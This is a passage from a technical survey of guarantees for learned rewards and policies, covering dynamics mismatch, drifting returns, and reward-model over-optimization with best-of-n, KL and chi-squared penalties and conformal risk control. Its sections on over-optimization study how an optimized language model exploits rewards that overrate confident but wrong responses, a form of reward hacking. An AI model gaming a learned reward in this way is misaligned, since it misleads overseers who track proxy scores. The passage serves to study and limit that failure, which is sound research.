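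The largest reduction in demonstrations came with a list of 100 mazes that had three goals of unknown value. When the learner chose mazes by gain, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that it reached with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the cells she could reach were worth the same.

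This fivefold saving came from the version without a warm-up, which the theorem doesn't cover. With a warm-up lasting a third of the budget, the method caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The theorem's warm-up is far longer and would take millions of trips in the two-building example. The simulated demonstrators also followed the assumed rule exactly, with the same c that the learner used.

### When the dynamics are only estimates

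So far, we have assumed that the learner knows the dynamics of every environment. If it estimates them from data, or learns from a demonstrator whose environment differs from its own, a bound needs a term for the resulting error.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the gap between the learner's return and the demonstrator's is at most

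ε_π / (1 − γ) + γ(C + 1)R √(2ε_P) / (1 − γ)².

Here ε_π measures how poorly the learned policy predicts the demonstrator's actions, and ε_P is the average KL divergence between the true and estimated dynamics on her data. C bounds how much more often the learner visits any state-action pair than she does, and R is the largest learned reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions.

The dynamics error has the extra factor 1/(1 − γ) because a wrong prediction at one step puts the system in the wrong state, which can affect every later reward. Suppose γ = 0.9, C = 2, rewards lie between −1 and 1, there are two actions, and the learner estimates every 50% chance as 52%. The second term is then about 18, while the largest possible gap, including the bonus for randomness, is about 27. Both returns are measured by the learned reward, so any error in the reward itself would be additional.

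Wei and colleagues estimate the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics together with her reward, using a prior on how accurate those beliefs are. If the prior strongly favors accurate beliefs, the learner in effect plans against the worst dynamics that still fit the data, which makes it cautious in situations the data don't cover.

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, consider a learner that matches how often the demonstrator visits each state, although its own environment works differently. Compared with a learner whose demonstrator shares its environment, it loses at most

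γR × D / (1 − γ)²,

where R is now the largest true reward. D is the largest difference between the two environments' next-state probabilities, summed over next states. Moving one percentage point of probability from one state to another makes D = 0.02. If R is 1, the limit is 1.8 for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.99 it is 198, and no two policies can differ by more than 200.

An example from the same paper shows how the loss arises. One action leads to a good state with a reward of 1 per step, and another leads to a bad state with a reward of −1. In the demonstrator's environment, the good action fails 10% of the time. It never fails in the learner's environment, but the learner still matches how often the demonstrator reached each state, so it chooses the bad state 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the resulting loss is 1.8. Viano and colleagues call their bound tight because the loss in this example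 is proportional to D. But the bound is 18 here, ten times the actual loss, so it may grow faster with the horizon than the loss does.

The proposed remedy is to train the learner against an imaginary opponent who takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst possible move. Setting 1 − α to 10% removes the loss in the example, because the learner treats the visits to the bad state as caused by the opponent. However, the general bound for this method is looser than the original. In simulated grids, the robust learner stayed close to the best possible performance as the mismatch grew, while the standard one deteriorated. When there was little mismatch, the robust learner sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one. The main results use the best-performing α for each task, but an analyst who cannot measure the true reward would have to guess it.

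### Hidden states

In many settings the learner cannot observe the state at all. A chatbot sees what a user types but not what the user believes or wants. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that estimates the hidden state from past observations, using an estimated model of the dynamics. It then learns a reward from Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories. Their bound on the reward error has three parts:

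- a sampling error, which shrinks as people make more comparisons;
- an error from the inexact dynamics, which doesn't;
- a bias from the regularisation that keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons cover some directions poorly.

The second part could grow without limit, since each estimate of the hidden state builds on the last. Zolnouri and Cayci give a condition that prevents this. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two hidden states under the same action, and κ_O the smallest overlap between the observations that any two hidden states produce. If

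α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_O)

is below 1, each step multiplies the old error by at most α and adds a new error of at most some e. The expected total never exceeds e/(1 − α), or 5e when α = 0.8.

The condition is strict. Suppose a patient is either calm or restless and remains so at each step with probability 0.9. The overlap κ_P is then 0.2, and α is below 1 only if κ_O exceeds 0.92, which means calm and restless patients look almost the same to the robot. The theorem therefore doesn't cover slowly changing states that the robot can observe fairly well, though these may be among the easier ones to track in practice.

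### Returns that drift

Off-policy evaluation does not infer a reward, but it also needs a fixed environment. Suppose a policy's expected return falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.6 over 1,000 nights. Its average is 0.7, and Hoeffding's inequality typically gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.66. That bound is correct for the past average, but tomorrow's expected return is only 0.6, and if the trend continues it will be 0.56 in 200 nights.

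One could assume that the environment changes slowly. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, prove that if the next-state probabilities change by at most ε_P per episode and the expected rewards by at most ε_R, a policy's return changes by at most

γRε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

per episode. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and both changes limited to 0.001, this is 10. Returns can only range from −100 to 100, so after 20 episodes the limit excludes nothing. In some problems the returns really do change this fast, so a better proof would not help.

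They therefore make an assumption about the return itself, namely that it follows a smooth trend over time. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, use such a trend to forecast a policy's return:

1. For each past episode, they estimate what the new policy would have earned then, using per-decision importance sampling.
2. They fit a curve to these estimates by least squares, such as a straight line or a sum of waves.
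3. They extend the curve to the next episode.

The forecast is a weighted sum of the past estimates. Fitting a straight line to 1,000 episodes gives the newest episode a weight of 0.004 and the oldest a weight of −0.002, while a plain average gives each episode 0.001. The weights are negative in the first third of the record, so a high return there lowers the forecast by making the trend look worse. Chandak and colleagues found that doing worse on some of the old data can help a search for good future policies.

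A forecast also needs more data than an average. If the noise is the same in every episode, forecasting the next episode with a straight line takes about four times as many episodes as averaging does for the same precision. Forecasting as far ahead as the record goes back takes about 28 times as many as averaging. More flexible curves follow the trend better but increase the variance. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) proposes a way to choose the time features from the data.

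To make forecasting safe, Chandak and colleagues combine it with the Seldonian test. The current policy's future return is now uncertain too, so they compute a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the current policy, each with half the permitted failure probability. They switch to the candidate only if its lower bound is higher than the current policy's upper bound. They compute these bounds with the wild bootstrap, which repeatedly refits the curve after randomly altering the residuals, so the stated confidence is approximate.

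Ordinary evaluation is the special case where the curve is a horizontal line, so this assumption is weaker than stationarity. It still rules out jumps. If the hospital opens a new building overnight, the trend from the old one can't be relied on to predict returns in the new one. An analyst can check how well the curve fits past returns, but not whether the next episode will follow it.

The assumption also requires that the policy's actions don't affect the drift. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that collects a reward of 8 a day by walking or 10 by running, but running wears out its motors and reduces later rewards from both. Suppose each day of running reduces all later rewards by 1%. Over 100 days, a robot that always runs collects about 634, while one that always walks collects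 800. On any given day, running still yields more than walking, so a method that treats the decline as external will keep choosing to run.

Chandak and colleagues replace stationarity with "higher-order stationarity", which lets returns change, but only by a fixed rule. The rule depends only on a policy's current return and on which policy the robot runs. Their method first estimates what the new policy would have earned in each past episode. It then estimates how that return would have changed if the robot had been running the new policy all along, and projects the change forward. The assumption fails if equal returns can have different causes. Two robots might both earn 7 today by walking, one because its motors are worn and the other because the corridor is crowded this week, and only the second robot's return will recover.

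## When optimization shifts the data

Training changes what a system does, so data can stop representing its behavior even if corridors, patients and demonstrators all stay the same. Suppose a language model receives prompt x with probability p(x) and gives response y with probability π(y|x). A change in the incoming cases, such as more medical questions, alters p. Policy-induced shift alters π and is usually more dangerous. New prompts have no particular tendency to fall where the learned reward is wrong, whereas an optimizer raises the probability of whatever scores well, including every response the learned reward overrates.

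Suppose that 63 of every 64 responses from a base model are worth 0.5, and the learned reward scores them correctly. The remaining response is worth 0, but the learned reward scores it 0.8 because of its confident tone. The table shows the effect of best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses.

| n | Chance of keeping an overrated response | Mean learned score | Mean true reward |
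|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 6.1% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 64 | 63.5% | 0.69 | 0.18 |

A company that watches only the learned score sees steady improvement. The learned reward is right 98% of the time on the base model's outputs.

### How coverage limits the damage

The split into predicted return and prediction error showed that a certificate needs a limit on the average error under the new policy. Coverage supplies one. Let err be the learned reward minus the true reward for a given prompt and response, let e be its root-mean-square value under the base policy π₀, and let w = π/π₀ be the density ratio, which is how many times as likely the new policy makes a response. Averaging under the new policy is the same as averaging under the base policy with weights w, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

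average |err| under π = E₀[w × |err|] ≤ √E₀[w²] × √E₀[err²] = e × √E₀[w²].

The average of w² under the base policy equals the average of w under the new one. If no ratio exceeds C, that average is at most C, and

average |err| under π ≤ e√C.

Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely (see the section on off-policy evaluation). With e = 0.1, the average error is therefore at most 0.2 for n = 4 and 0.8 for n = 64. The example above has this e, and its actual errors are 0.05 and 0.51. Using the average ratio instead of n, which is n²/(2n − 1) for best-of-n, lowers the limits to 0.15 and 0.57, so the limit at n = 64 is close to the actual error.

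Better analysis can't remove the growth with √n, because *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs problems in which best-of-n's policy loss is at least about 0.17 × e√n, which is about 0.13 for n = 64 and e = 0.1.

The bound is useful only if e is measured accurately and C is moderate. To measure e, people have to label a random sample of the base policy's responses to the prompts it will receive, since accuracy on a public benchmark is measured on a different distribution. For the policies discussed earlier, which are proportional to π₀ × exp(η × score) with scores between 0 and 1, C is at most exp(η). With e = 0.1, the bound can be as high as 0.27 for η = 2 and 1.2 for η = 5, and the second figure is more than the range of the scores. For other policies, the ratios can be extremely large on long responses, as they were for importance weights.

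### Why a Kullback–Leibler penalty is not enough

The usual way to restrain the policy is to penalize its KL divergence from the base model. This divergence is the average of log w under the new policy. Because the logarithm shrinks large ratios, a policy can make a very rare response thousands of times as likely while barely increasing the penalty. Two cases show this effect, each with an error on a single response and e equal to 1.

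| Error of the response | Probability under base policy | Probability under new policy | Average error under new policy | KL divergence | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.006 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 1 | 0.00001 | 2 |

The KL divergence falls almost to zero while the average error stays at 1. The average ratio reflects the change, and e√2 = 1.4 remains a valid limit in both rows.

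Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this for heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. If the learned reward has a heavy upper tail under the base policy, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average learned reward above M and a KL divergence from the base policy below ε. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the learned reward, and the true reward has light tails, that policy may have no higher average true reward than the base policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

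With light tails the penalty does work. For any t > 0, a general inequality limits the average of t × err under the new policy to K + log E₀[exp(t × err)], where K is the KL divergence. If errors under the base policy are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing the best t leaves

average error ≤ σ√(2K).

For best-of-n, K = log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 for n = 64, so normal errors with σ = 0.1 could average at most 0.25 among the selected responses. In the first example, they averaged 0.51 with the same root-mean-square error, because one response in 64 was overrated by eight standard deviations, which makes the error distribution far from normal.

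Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. It still does not restore a useful bound. If errors lie between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma limits the shift in the average error only to √(2K), where K is the KL divergence. That limit is already 0.2 when K is 0.02, however small e was.

To see how heavy the tails are in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models of the time, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would overrate. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and gained only about 0.02 in average score. These results suggest that the two models' errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, because the search could have missed extreme errors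 and light-tailed scores don't guarantee light-tailed errors. Their positive theorem, that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, also assumes that errors are independent of the true reward, which they doubt.

### A penalty that matches the bound

If e√(average ratio) limits the error, a learner can subtract it. Write C(π) for the average ratio of a policy π, and let the learner choose the policy π̂ that maximizes

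V(π; R̂) − e√C(π).

This quantity is never higher than the policy's true return. For any other policy π′,

V(π̂; R*) ≥ V(π̂; R̂) − e√C(π̂) ≥ V(π′; R̂) − e√C(π′) ≥ V(π′; R*) − 2e√C(π′).

The bound now depends only on the competitor's ratio, not the chosen policy's. If the competitor is the base policy, then C = 1, and the learner can do worse than the base model by at most 2e. If the competitor is a better policy with C = 4, and e = 0.1, the learner falls short of it by at most 0.4. A greedy learner, which maximizes R̂ alone, has no such guarantee, because its loss also depends on e√C(π̂) and it can choose a policy with a very large C.

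This is the same pessimism as in the earlier results on comparisons, but it doesn't need a linear reward. The average ratio minus 1 is the chi-squared divergence, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds a practical training method, χPO, on it. χPO modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward. DPO implicitly includes a KL penalty through a logarithm of the density ratio. χPO changes only that function, so that it penalizes large ratios far more.

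Its guarantee requires "single-policy" coverage, meaning that the number of comparisons grows with C(π′) for the policy one hopes to match. Greedy methods generally need the data to cover every policy the learner might choose. The single-policy guarantee also requires that the compared responses come from the base policy and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage cannot be enough when no single reward explains the preferences. They also show that a popular remedy, adding a term to DPO that encourages imitation of the base model's responses, can fail when the class of policies is nonconvex, as it is for language models.

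Even with single-policy coverage, a useful guarantee can require a very small e. If the base model writes the ideal answer once in 10,000 attempts, a policy that always writes it has C = 10,000. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 against that policy then requires an e of 0.0005 or less.

### Measured over-optimization

Nobody can observe the true reward of millions of responses, so experiments on over-optimization put a second model in its place. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, established the design. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the role of human raters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. The researchers then optimized against a proxy and recorded the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gains in gold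 score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. They fitted the first formula to results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. By this formula the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the entire gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence.

Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance. A KL penalty acted like stopping early, since the gold score at any given divergence was the same with and without it. Methods such as DPO also show this decline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of models trained with these methods.

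The decline in the gold score is evidence about the kind of error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normal with equal variance. Every gain of 1 in the proxy then brings an expected gain of 0.5 in the gold score, so the proxy overstates the improvement, but the expected gold score never falls as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall requires some other pattern of error, such as a group of responses that the proxy badly overrates.

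How far a given number of comparisons can carry a policy was unclear until recently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling. If the rewards of possible responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average reward by more than

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence from the base policy, M the number of comparisons, and p the probability that a response in the data suits a new prompt. The first term comes from the inequality for light tails, applied to the reward instead of the error. For the second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m). With p = 1, the ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. The theory recommends letting K grow like log(pM), so ten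 times as many comparisons justify raising the KL budget by only 2.3.

Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Each proxy learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 80% for a line in √M. A line in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the data for that proxy don't determine the exact formula. The trend persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when noise reversed about a third of the labels, and it appeared even though the gold scores weren't normally distributed. The theorem, however, only gives an upper bound on what optimization can achieve, so a policy that stays within the recommended budget could still do badly.

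*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies judge models that read two stories and write down which is better. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters then learned from the gold judge's verdicts, some answering immediately and others reasoning first. Each Qwen3 judge supplied the preferences for about 460 steps of training a story-writing policy, while the gold judge periodically rated the policy on an Elo scale.

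On pairs of human-written stories, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size than judges that answered immediately. But the judge that answered immediately trained the policy with the higher peak score in seven of eight matched comparisons, and its average advantage across all eight was 126 points. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's score rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, this means the gold judge would prefer the earlier version about 85% of the time. A policy trained with an untrained version of the same judge scored 542 at the end of that run. A judge checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

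The density-ratio bound suggests one reason why accuracy predicted so little. The judges' accuracy was measured on stories written by people, and the policies soon wrote stories unlike those. In one of the better runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues do not claim a mechanism. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and the gold judge answers immediately, so it may favour judges that do the same. A different judge, with 235 billion parameters, preferred the stories from the immediate judges' policies in 42 of 80 pairs, close to an even split.

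A stronger penalty did not always help. Among five strengths of DPO's built-in penalty, the weakest gave the highest gold rating over the period measured. A divergence penalty restrains good changes along with bad ones, and choosing its strength requires some evidence about true quality.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal methods get that evidence from recorded outcomes and require no theory of how the learned reward goes wrong. Suppose people score 99 responses, and the company calculates how far the learned reward exceeds each human score. It takes the 95th smallest excess as its limit. If the next response's excess is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, it stays within the limit with probability at least 95%. In general, with n calibration cases, the limit for a probability of at least 1 − δ is the excess with rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

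The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the learned reward is, because a bad one just produces a large limit. It covers a single new case, and the 95% is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. For a particular set of 99, the true probability is typically between 90% and 98%.

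Training changes the distribution of the policy's responses, so new responses are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data. The total-variation distance between the old and new distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Coverage is the probability of one such event, staying within the limit, so it falls by at most this distance.

In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) prove this for a training method that uses conformal thresholds to decide how many attempts a model makes at each problem. A case counts as covered if the correct answer is among those the threshold keeps. They calibrated a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with a target of 88% coverage, then tested it on harder material.

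| Test questions | Estimated distance | Theoretical minimum | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Coverage dropped steadily but stayed above the minimum each time. However, Fayyazi and colleagues estimated the distances from a few features, such as solve rates and word overlap. Apart from sampling error, comparing features can only understate the distance between the full distributions, so the true minimums may be lower than those in the table. Also, the questions in this test changed for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

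Optimization can weaken a guarantee more. Best-of-4 sampling can be at a total variation distance of 0.47 from the base policy, which reduces a 95% coverage guarantee to 48%. The density ratio gives a better bound here. Best-of-4 makes any event at most four times as likely as it is under the base policy, so a 5% error rate rises to at most 20%, and coverage is still at least 80%. For best-of-64, neither method gives a useful guarantee.

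If the ratio is known, weighting each case, including the new one, by its density ratio w can restore the full guarantee. The limit is the smallest value for which calibration cases with an excess at or below it have at least a share 1 − δ of the total weight, including the new case's weight. The new case's excess is treated as infinite, so a finite limit exists only if that case has at most a share δ of the total weight. Since calibration weights average 1, a 95% limit needs about 19 calibration cases per unit of the largest weight, or 76 for best-of-4 and 1,216 for best-of-64. The correction works equally well for a known change in the incoming cases.

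### Conformal policy control

Weighting certifies a policy fixed in advance, but a developer would rather use the data to decide how far to depart from a safe policy. Trying many candidates and keeping the one that departs furthest while still looking safe would reintroduce the selection bias described earlier. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of how far to depart part of the calibration.

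The user names a loss between 0 and B, for instance 1 for a false medical claim and 0 otherwise, and the highest acceptable average loss, α. There must also be a safe policy π₀ whose average loss is already at most α. It could be last year's system. The method works as follows:

1. Record what the safe policy did and what losses followed, and set aside some of the records for calibration.
2. Train an optimized policy π₁ in any way at all.
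3. For a cap β, define a regulated policy that gives each action a probability proportional to the smaller of π₁ and β × π₀.
4. Starting from a very small β, raise the cap step by step. At each step, estimate the regulated policy's average loss from the weighted calibration records, adding an imaginary record that has the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss B.
5. Stop before the estimate first exceeds α, and deploy the regulated policy with the last acceptable cap.

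With a tiny cap, the regulated policy is the safe one, and with a huge cap it is the optimized one.

Suppose 30% of the ward robot's trips by route A and 2% of its trips by route B lead to a complaint. The safe policy takes A on 10% of trips, so its complaint rate is 4.8%. The optimized policy takes A on 90% of trips, which raises the rate to 27.2%. The hospital tolerates 10%. With unlimited data, the method gives β = 0.4. The smaller values are then 0.04 for A and 0.1 for B, so the robot takes A on 0.04/0.14 = 29% of trips, and exactly 10% of all trips lead to a complaint. With only 100 calibration records, the imaginary complaint would add almost 3 percentage points to the estimate at that cap, so the method would give a lower cap.

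For a language model, summing the smaller values over all possible texts is infeasible. Rejection sampling avoids the sum. The system draws an action from the safe policy and accepts it with probability π₁/(β × π₀), or always if that ratio exceeds 1. In the ward, the robot keeps every A that the safe policy proposes and 28% of the Bs, which gives the same 29%. Regulation adds computing time because the robot needs about three draws per trip.

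The theorem limits the average loss to

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε is the expected relative change in the cap when one calibration record replaces another. If α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 14.5%. The proof needs no model of the reward or the loss. It does need both policies to give some probability to every action that either might take. It also uses exact weights that are too expensive to compute, so the software approximates them, and the theorem doesn't strictly cover the approximation.

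The method controls an average over situations and calibration sets. A complaint rate of 10% could mean 20% in one half of the ward and none in the other. A hospital with an unlucky calibration set could also exceed 10% throughout, whereas a Seldonian test limits the probability of that. And if a learned cost model supplies the losses, the method controls only the predicted loss.

Prinster and colleagues report three experiments in the main paper. The first tested a related calibration rule, which removes doubtful claims from a chatbot's medical answers. Over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below every target, and the rule kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. One of the alternatives was at a disadvantage because it guarantees control with high probability, which requires it to be more conservative.

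The second experiment, on three data sets, regulated a policy that chose which data points to label next, allowing 20% of the points to violate a constraint. Regulation kept violations at that level. In some cases the final predictions were also better than without regulation, apparently because the unregulated policy wasted selections on forbidden regions.

In the third, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulated version of molecular design. Without regulation, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Regulation held the rate near the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% slightly improved the search. An infeasible proposal in a simulator is merely wasted, but a hospital would have to choose a much smaller tolerance α, which is likely to reduce performance more.

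### When the population changes too

Conformal policy control accounts for the shift that the new policy creates, because the developer knows both policies' probabilities. It assumes that the distribution of incoming cases stays the same. If that distribution changes, the developer has to recalibrate or accept some excess risk.

A Seldonian test can allow in advance for a change in the sizes of groups, provided the cases within each group look as they did before. The algorithm in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) weights each test record by its group's new share divided by its old share, then computes the usual high-confidence bound. If the user can give only a range for the new shares, the algorithm uses the worst combination in that range. In experiments with census records and university entrance exams, its models continued to meet their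 fairness requirements after such a shift, while those from existing methods did not.

The same calculation applies to safety. Suppose a language model gives harmful answers to 1% of general questions and 8% of medical ones. If 10% of the test questions are medical, the overall rate is 1.7%, and the model passes a test with a threshold of 3%. If up to half of the questions in deployment may be medical, the overall rate could reach 4.5%, and a weighted test with enough data rejects the model. Medical questions have a weight of 5 in this test, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 25 times as many records for the same margin.

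Multiplying the weights combines both corrections. With group weights of up to 5 and best-of-4 sampling, the largest combined weight is 20. The result still depends on the cases within each group staying the same, but they change when users learn to rephrase harmful requests as innocent ones.
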